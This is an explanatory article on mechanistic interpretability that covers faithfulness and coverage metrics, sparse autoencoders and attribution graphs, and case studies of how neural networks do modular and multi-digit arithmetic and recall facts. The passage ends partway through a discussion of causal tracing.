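# Why some task domains resist mechanistic explanation more than others

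## What counts as explaining a behaviour, and how coverage is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its output. Most of the work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. The procedures such a model follows come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and researchers can inspect every one of those numbers without knowing what they do together. Researchers have explained how models do some kinds of task much better than others, and it is not obvious whether the tasks, the tools or the choice of what to study is responsible.

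A mechanistic explanation accounts for a model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and the causal steps between them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two standards. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if each of its steps matches what happens inside the model at that stage. For example, a memorised table of sums and a procedure for carrying digits give identical answers, so an explanation that mistook one for the other could be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. Most of the field's numerical scores measure something closer to behavioural faithfulness.

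Coverage is how much of a behaviour an explanation accounts for, and over how many inputs. A coverage figure means little without the metric and baseline used to calculate it.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the standard description. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions:

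stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Each head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" computed at that position and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the "values" at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function to get the activation of one neuron, and multiplies the activations by a second matrix.

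After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. This subtraction cancels out the effect of components that raise both logits equally.

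### Features, neurons and dictionaries

A feature is a direction or unit in the model's activity that represents something a person can name. Rai and colleagues suggest "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as features for the token "dog". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes explanation much harder than if each neuron carried one feature. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons, so features share units and interfere with one another.

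A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes the feature activations

f = g(W(x − b) + c)

where x is the model's activity vector, W, b and c are learned, and g sets most of the results to zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its activation, to rebuild x. A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It takes an MLP layer's input and learns to imitate the layer's output, so that it can stand in for the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. None of these dictionaries rebuilds its target perfectly.

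Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested subject-verb agreement in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B and found that about 200 raw MLP neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely. Circuits of the same size built from SAE features did no better. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output vector instead of the neuron activations, which alone made circuits about a hundred times larger. The choice of tool can therefore greatly change how complex a task appears. The neuron result comes from four sets of simple template sentences, so it does not show that neurons would work as well for less regular behaviour.

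### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour. Rai and colleagues give a simple example, taken from earlier work on a toy model, of a circuit that continues repeated text. After the fragments "D" and "urs" (from "Dursley") appear, one attention head records at "urs" that "D" came before it. When "D" appears again, a second head finds that record and raises the logit of "urs".

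Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the model's components. Ablation switches a component off or fixes it at a neutral value. Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity on another input. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", and the same sentence about Italy with "Rome". In noising, a researcher runs the France prompt with one head's activity copied from the Italy run. If the model no longer prefers "Paris" to "Rome", the head's original activity was necessary. In denoising, the researcher runs the Italy prompt with one component's activity copied from the France run, and measures how much of the preference for "Paris" returns. This tests whether the component is sufficient.

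The two tests can disagree when a behaviour involves more than one head. If either of two heads can supply the answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one is enough to recover the behaviour. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not recover it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) therefore combines noising and denoising to distinguish OR gates, AND gates and "ADDER" gates, whose inputs each contribute a share.

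The result also depends on the neutral value that replaces a component's activity. Setting the activity to zero can put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so performance may drop because of the unusual state rather than the loss of the component. Replacing the activity with its average over many inputs is milder, but can also produce an unusual state. For example, if a component's activity always lies on a circle, its average falls inside the circle, where the activity never goes. Copying the activity from a real alternative input avoids that problem, although the result then depends on which input is chosen.

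### Faithfulness and necessity

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or replacement model reproduces the behaviour of the full model. To measure it for a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see what is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the normalised form:

faithfulness = (circuit score − baseline) / (full-model score − baseline)

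The score is usually a logit difference, and the baseline is the score with every component ablated. A result of 0 means the circuit scores the same as the baseline, and 1 means it matches the full model's score.

Suppose a full model has a logit difference of 4.0, a circuit alone reaches 3.3, and the baseline is 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. If the baseline is instead −1.0, because the fully ablated model gives the wrong answer a higher logit, the same circuit scores 4.3 / 5.0 = 0.86. Some researchers omit the baseline, which is equivalent to setting it to zero and gives 0.83. The choice of baseline changes the scores of weak circuits much more. A circuit that reaches only 1.0 scores 0.14 with the first baseline and 0.40 with the second. A gap of that size between two task domains could come entirely from their baselines.

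Real measurements vary more than those in the example, because changing the ablation also changes the circuit's own score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the best-known language-model circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave something to" with the recipient's name, Mary. The original test gave 87%, without subtracting a baseline. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%, and other reasonable choices produced scores below 0%. Results also differed widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

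Part of this sensitivity arises because different ablations remove different information. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a faithful circuit must include the parts that work this out. Averaging over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and Mueller and colleagues make the same point about the alternative input used for patching.

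Faithfulness can also exceed 1, so it isn't a true percentage. This happens when the parts outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, so that ablating them raises the score. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, both for processing ambiguous sentences. Faithfulness also depends on circuit size, since the whole model trivially scores 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure it at a range of circuit sizes and report the area under the curve, or the area between the curve and 1.

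Necessity asks the opposite question: what remains if researchers ablate the circuit and keep everything else?

necessity score = (score without the circuit − baseline) / (full-model score − baseline)

The best score here is 0. If removing the circuit in the example left a logit difference of 1.2, the score against the first baseline would be 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.20. Arora and colleagues call this quantity "completeness", but the same word is also used for an attribution graph score where 1 is best.

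A circuit can do well on faithfulness but badly on necessity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes 16 circuits in a model built as a test bed for interpretability. When limited to 20 neurons, 14 of the circuits kept at least 95% of the full model's performance. Removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some words, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but much of the word's probability remained after the circuit was removed. This suggests that the model has redundant pathways, in which case an explanation of one pathway would be correct but incomplete.

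Discarding such explanations would be a mistake. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, argue that requiring necessity can be too strict when several mechanisms contribute in parallel, as they often found. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies a more discriminating test to single weights, in which an explanation has to predict on which inputs removing the weight will hurt performance and on which it will make no difference. This test therefore includes the second half of coverage, the range of inputs, which an average over one narrow set of prompts leaves out.

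### Scores for attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced which other features and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one by replacing the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The part of the MLP output that the transcoder's features fail to reproduce stays in the graph as error nodes, which are uninterpreted and can't be traced further back. Adding these errors back makes the replacement's output exactly match the model's on that prompt. Because this match is guaranteed by construction, it isn't evidence that the mechanism is right.

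Two scores measure how much of the graph runs through features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the definitions in full. First, take the absolute strength of each connection and rescale, so that the connections into any node sum to one. Call the resulting table Â. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at the prompt's tokens and never starts from an error node:

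replacement = sum of B(output, token) over all tokens in the prompt

The completeness score is local. For each node v, let f(v) be the fraction of its direct input that comes from features or tokens. Then

completeness = sum of B(output, v) × f(v), divided by the sum of B(output, v)

with the output node itself included at weight one.

Suppose a token drives one feature, that feature drives a second, and the second drives the output, and error nodes supply 10% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is 0.90, since every node has 90% of its input accounted for. Replacement is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. With six steps, completeness would still be 0.90, but replacement would fall to 0.53. Long chains therefore score worse on replacement even if the dictionary is equally good at every step, which matters for any comparison between one-step and multi-step tasks. The scores also depend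 on the type of transcoder. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues obtained replacement scores of 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer and 0.61 with a cross-layer one, while completeness rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

Both scores count a feature as explained even if nobody can say what it stands for. They also ignore sign, so a path that works against the answer counts as much as one that supports it. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head moved it from that position. As a separate check, Ameisen and colleagues run perturbation experiments, in which they change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

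### Loss recovered and training compute

Another common measure tests a dictionary on ordinary text. Researchers insert an SAE's reconstruction into the model and record the rise in loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that actually comes next. They often convert the result into "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss after ablation − original loss)

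The ablation here removes the activity that the SAE is supposed to reconstruct, and the ablated model may do little better than guessing. The denominator is therefore very large, so nearly any reconstruction scores well.

A stricter measure is how much less compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one with the SAE inserted. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in compute. Suppose loss falls with the 0.05th power of compute. Cutting compute tenfold would then raise a loss of 2.0 only to about 2.24. If ablation gives a loss of 12, an SAE that causes this rise has "recovered" about 98% of the loss, but the model now has the loss of one trained with a tenth of the compute. These figures are invented, but the size of the effect is realistic. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites a measurement on OpenAI's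 GPT-4 in which inserting an SAE gave the loss of a model trained with just 10% of GPT-4's compute.

This criticism seems right, but the compute figure also has weaknesses. It depends on a fitted curve for how loss falls with scale, and a dictionary that fails on much of the text may still capture the behaviour a researcher cares about. Neither number shows where the dictionary fails. Most text consists of easy, common continuations, so a dictionary could miss nearly everything a model does in a rare domain and barely change the average.

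### Three senses in which a domain may resist

When researchers report that a kind of task resists explanation, they may mean that present tools miss it. Subject-verb agreement is a mild example, since its circuits looked large until Arora and colleagues changed the unit of analysis and the method for scoring neurons. Frozen attention is a more serious example, because a graph that takes attention as given will show little of a behaviour that depends mainly on where heads attend.

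They may mean instead that present methods could produce an explanation but would take too much compute or labour. Zhuo and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that doubling the dictionary cut the unexplained variance in MLP outputs by about 11%. If that trend held, halving the unexplained part would take a dictionary roughly 76 times as large. The extrapolation is loose because they measured only a fourfold range of sizes, but they say compute kept them from going further. People also have to label the features and check the graph.

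The last possibility is that no short explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, an explanation uses regularities to replace many observations with something shorter. A list of unrelated telephone numbers has no such regularities, so a faithful account of how a model recites it would be about as long as the list. They also suggest that a model's computation may depend on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. An explanation in terms of those concepts could be short and still be of no use to a person.

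A low coverage score can mean that the tool is inadequate, that the explanation requires more compute, or that the behaviour has no short explanation. If a new tool raises the score with similar compute, the old tool was inadequate. Steady improvement with more compute suggests that compute was the limit. The absence of a short explanation is much harder to establish, because a new tool might succeed where every known tool has failed. The case for it therefore rests largely on theoretical arguments about how far a behaviour can be compressed.

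Of the several forms of empirical evidence about domains, case studies of single behaviours are the most detailed. A good one shows that a short explanation exists for some model and some family of prompts. But case studies are a poor basis for ranking domains, since each tends to use its own model, metric and ablation, and researchers favour tasks that look tractable. Mueller and colleagues chose two of the four tasks in their benchmark because the field had already studied them heavily, and the other two because it had not.

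Applying one method to several tasks removes some of that variation. Differences in scores then depend more on the tasks, although the method may still suit some tasks better than others, and the model has to be competent at all of them. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Small got 92% of the name-completion items right but none of the additions, so that model had no successful additions to explain. Studies of production models, which the public uses, extend the evidence to more capable systems and more varied behaviour. They usually examine one prompt at a time, chosen by the researchers, so a convincing graph explains how the model behaved on that prompt but doesn't show how many similar prompts the model handles in the same way.

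## Case studies of arithmetic

The most complete explanation of an arithmetic behaviour comes from networks trained only on that task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which totals wrap around at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. Five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15 and 15 − 12 = 3. Their main network adds modulo 113 and has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, so it must have learned a general procedure.

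### Addition on a circle

The procedure represents each number as an angle. Take a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network's embedding, the table that gives each input its starting vector, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. These are the coordinates of two points on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

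cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. A full turn leads back to the start, so the wrapping around needs no extra step. The output matrices then score every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The network has already computed both terms that contain a + b, so this step is only a weighted sum, which a matrix can do. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

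With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. The main network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. With equal weights, it totals about 1.4 over the five frequencies, and the right answer totals 5.

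Nanda and colleagues checked each step against the network's weights and activity. The matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along those directions, the predicted functions of a + b explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explains over 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with the formula raised the network's loss by only 3%.

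The ablations are even more convincing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activity raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random among the 113 answers. The explanation therefore does well on both faithfulness and necessity. It also covers every possible input and is far shorter than a table of all the sums.

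Few behaviours of a language model could be analysed this way. In the arithmetic case, researchers can list every input, the network's neurons serve no other task, and known mathematics suggests what to look for. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this procedure the Clock algorithm and found that a small change to the network could produce a different one. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights are constant, both adding modulo 59. The Clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and attention can do this. Without it, the second network averages the two points instead, which gives a point inside the circle:

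average = cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The line from the centre through this point depends only on a + b, but the distance from the centre depends on a − b. MLP neurons can easily compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, so they can double the angle and remove the ambiguity of sign. The logit for a candidate answer c is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

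Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because inputs with the same answer fall in the same pair of opposite slices.

Because of the extra factor, the slices should be hard to tell apart when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, since their average then falls near the centre. The Clock algorithm does not predict this. Zhong and colleagues tested the prediction by restricting each network to one circle at a time. The constant-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. That network was 33% accurate with one circle and 91% accurate with three, so the circles partly make up for one another's weak spots.

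As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher strengths. But by a fairly strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks for later analysis. So even on the field's best-explained task, the two formulas described a minority of the networks that learned it.

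It is now unclear whether Clock and Pizza are really two algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that they are one. They start from the observation that the input to a first-layer neuron has roughly the form

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are shifts that the network learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons together carry only the sum of the two points, which is the Pizza disc. If the shifts vary independently, the neurons carry both points separately. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the Clock network that Zhong's team had released and found the disc there too, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance in a group of neurons that shared a frequency. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the shifts in the two supposed types were distributed almost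 identically. An earlier paper from the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), had already proposed a single procedure for transformers and simpler networks.

The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain despite this result. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Both sides accept the circular inputs and the cosine-shaped scores but disagree about the step in between, even though the network is small enough to examine completely. Such disagreements seem likely to be harder to settle in a language model.

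Modular multiplication shows that a task's apparent resistance to explanation can come from the choice of mathematical description. Networks that learn it seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had been using frequencies that suit addition. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper's analysis orders the numbers by exponent, a few frequencies are again enough, and it shows that the network reduces multiplication to addition.

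### Heuristics and helices in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and their neurons also serve many other purposes. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied four open-weight models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts looked like "226 − 68 =", with numbers and answers short enough to be single tokens. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP layers produce the answer.

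That circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations, relative to a baseline in which every component is fixed at its average. This figure is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, so it measures how close the correct answer comes to having the highest logit rather than accuracy.

In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many of them respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One neuron activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to a number's remainder after division, to patterns of digits, or to two equal operands. For 226 − 68, each relevant neuron adds a little support for 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".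 They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, counting a match when the predicted and actual prompts overlapped by more than 60%. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so these models do not have one circuit for all arithmetic.

Switching off all the neurons of one heuristic type reduced accuracy, initially 95%, by an average of 29% on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. The researchers attribute the partial effect to several heuristics supporting each answer. When they instead chose neurons relevant to each prompt, ablating 25 per layer reduced Pythia-6.9B's accuracy to nearly zero at every stage of training they examined.

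The account explains errors less well. On average, prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons than prompts it got right, and the neurons' combined support for the right answer was only slightly lower on the prompts it got wrong. Knowing which heuristics apply to a prompt therefore does not predict very well whether the model will answer it correctly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, the residual stream represents a number as a generalised helix, a straight line combined with circles of several periods:

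helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that the researchers fit to the model's activity. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, the circle of period 2 tracks whether the number is even, and the line tracks its size.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran the model on a problem with a different first number, patched in the helix for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the model's actual activity, and then a summary of that activity with as many dimensions as the helix. They made the summary with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that makes no assumptions about numbers. The table gives the rise at the best layer.

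| Task | Actual activity | Helix | PCA summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix does better than the general-purpose summary on addition and subtraction, but worse on division, multiplication and the small equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations may have structure that the helix misses.

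"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies add using the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last position's activations better than a 27-dimensional PCA summary did.

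This is good evidence that the model represents the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that it computes the sum by rotation. Any procedure that found the sum and stored it in the usual number format would produce the same helix. The small networks have the same problem, since circular inputs and a circular output fit both the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced individual components only in GPT-J, and inferred the algorithm in the other two models mainly from the answer helix.

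Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts, one with no single coherent algorithm and the other with a specific one, may come from describing the model at different levels. Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 part of the helix for a + b and is active only above some threshold. It will respond to totals with particular last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a heuristic about remainders. A neuron that reads the period-100 part will respond to a range of totals. Many heuristics could therefore be parts of how the model reads a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the model uses periodic features to add, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

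The strong versions of the two claims cannot both be true. If rotation were the whole procedure, neurons that respond when the two operands are equal would have no obvious role, because the helix for a sum doesn't record which numbers were added. And if the heuristics had no common organisation, it would be surprising for nine parameters to capture so much of the model's activity. Most plausibly, the helix describes how these models store numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. How the models combine two helices into one remains the least certain part.

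A third case comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how the model adds 36 and 59 through two parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the rough size of the total. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, and numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, any estimate between 91 and 99 is enough to identify the total as 95. This differs from the method taught in schools, where a person adds the last digits first and carries the one.

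The two paths are consistent with either of the other accounts. The last-digit path matches a remainder heuristic or a period-10 circle, and the rough-size path matches a range heuristic or the helix's slower components. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, and this one shows that a production model can combine two partial answers into a full one.

### Symbols, words and code

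The same sum can appear as an equation, a word problem or a line of Python. If models used separate mechanisms for each format, explaining how they handle one would do little to explain how they handle the others. Three studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, searched for the important neurons separately in each of those three formats, using three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the ranking. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the faithfulness, although the researchers left attention and the earlier layers intact.

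Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit.

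The experiment may show only that the late layers use a similar code for answers in every format. The copied activity comes from late layers of a run on the same numbers, and a simple classifier can already decode the answer from some of those layers, so the transfer may just copy a finished answer into the failed run. That run could still have gone wrong earlier, when the model was extracting the numbers from the text. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attention pathway that carries numbers in simple prompts failed on word problems and code. The neurons' roles are also only partly stable. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in the 8-billion-parameter model had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats, though partial agreement was much higher.

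de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, asked whether knowing the circuit helps to predict success. They gave 13 models from six families 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They defined each model's numeric circuit as the 1% of MLP units with the largest estimated effect on problems in digits.

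The English circuit shared about a quarter of its units with the numeric one, while the Spanish and Italian circuits shared about an eighth to a seventh of theirs. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

For each problem, de Varda and colleagues measured "loading", the numeric circuit's total estimated contribution to the model's answer. Higher loading was associated with correct answers in English in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. At low loading, accuracy was close to zero. At high loading, the models often succeeded but could still fail, so the measure predicts failure better than success. In a detailed test on Llama-3.1-8B, loading explained 11.0% of the variance in correctness in English, nearly as much as the model's uncertainty about the next token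 (11.9%). In Spanish, loading explained only 5.3%, compared with 20.4% for uncertainty.

These predictions are useful, particularly because the method needs no answer key, but they don't explain how the models calculate. De Varda and colleagues say they have not linked the units to an algorithm. Researchers can apparently learn which parts of a model matter, and use that knowledge, long before they know what those parts compute.

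Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared arithmetic with language by extracting circuits for ten tasks in five models and testing how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Circuits for calculating with digits and with number words were similar, and both were largely separate from circuits for grammatical agreement and word meaning. The required operation mattered more than the wording, since models generally used different circuits to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words and to calculate it.

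The separation is clearer in function than in structure. Even related tasks shared a fairly small proportion of their connections, and Kisako and colleagues warn that a few shared connections may account for much of the performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a spelling-out circuit of fixed size could also do a reasonable amount of calculation. The researchers suspect that it contained connections the spelling task didn't need, because in Qwen3-8B such transfer shrank when they limited each circuit to the connections its task required. If the separation holds up, explaining how a model does arithmetic gives little direct help in explaining how it handles language, and each domain needs its own evidence.

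### Longer numbers and several operations

Most of these results concern very small sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark used operands below 100, and the studies by Nikankin and by Naganna kept answers to about 1,000 or less so that each would fit in one token. This makes the experiments manageable, because the model has to finish the whole calculation before a single prediction. A longer answer takes several predictions, and the first may depend on the last digits of the operands. For example, 4,998 + 5,001 is 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 is 10,000, so a model that writes from left to right has to work out the carries before it writes anything.

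The mechanisms for short sums probably do not extend unchanged to long ones. Two numbers below 100 have only 199 possible totals, which a few thousand neurons that respond to overlapping ranges and remainders can tell apart, but two ten-digit numbers have about 20 billion. A model that adds such numbers reliably must reuse some procedure across digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently from those they studied.

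To reduce noise, researchers usually find circuits using only problems that the model answers correctly, which narrows the evidence further. GPT-J, for example, gets about a fifth of two-digit additions wrong, and an explanation based on its correct answers may not apply to these errors.

Some studies cover problems with several operations. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends modular addition to up to five inputs, though in small networks trained for the purpose. Half of the problems that de Varda and colleagues used have three terms, and Kisako and colleagues used three-term expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3. Kisako and colleagues found that the circuit for calculating an expression could not fully perform the task of naming which part to calculate first, and the circuit for naming that part could not fully perform the calculation. They suggest that the models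 may not work through an expression in steps as a person would. Their word problems do require several steps, but models that had to answer immediately got most of them wrong. Llama-3.1-8B answered 11.4% correctly and Qwen3-8B 36.8%, which left relatively few correct answers to explain.

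## Case studies of factual recall

A model that has learned to add can compute sums with a procedure instead of storing each one, but most facts can't be computed this way. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" indicates that he played basketball, so a model that knows this must have stored it during training, along with many other facts. Researchers broadly agree on how a stored fact travels through a transformer to the output, but they have had much less success explaining how the weights store it.

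### The route from subject to answer

A model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Researchers call the Space Needle the subject and Seattle the attribute. In the standard account, early MLP layers add information about the subject, including its city, to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention heads at the end of the prompt then attend to that position and copy over the attribute needed to complete the prompt. The remaining layers raise the logit of "Seattle" until it is the top prediction.

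Much of the evidence about the subject's position comes from causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first run the model on the prompt and record its activity. Next they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the recorded activity at one layer and one token position:

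indirect effect = P(answer) in the noisy run with one state restored − P(answer) in the noisy run

This is a form of denoising that corrupts the input with noise instead of using a second prompt. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, restoring the activity had a large effect in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where MLPs contributed much more than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store the fact.

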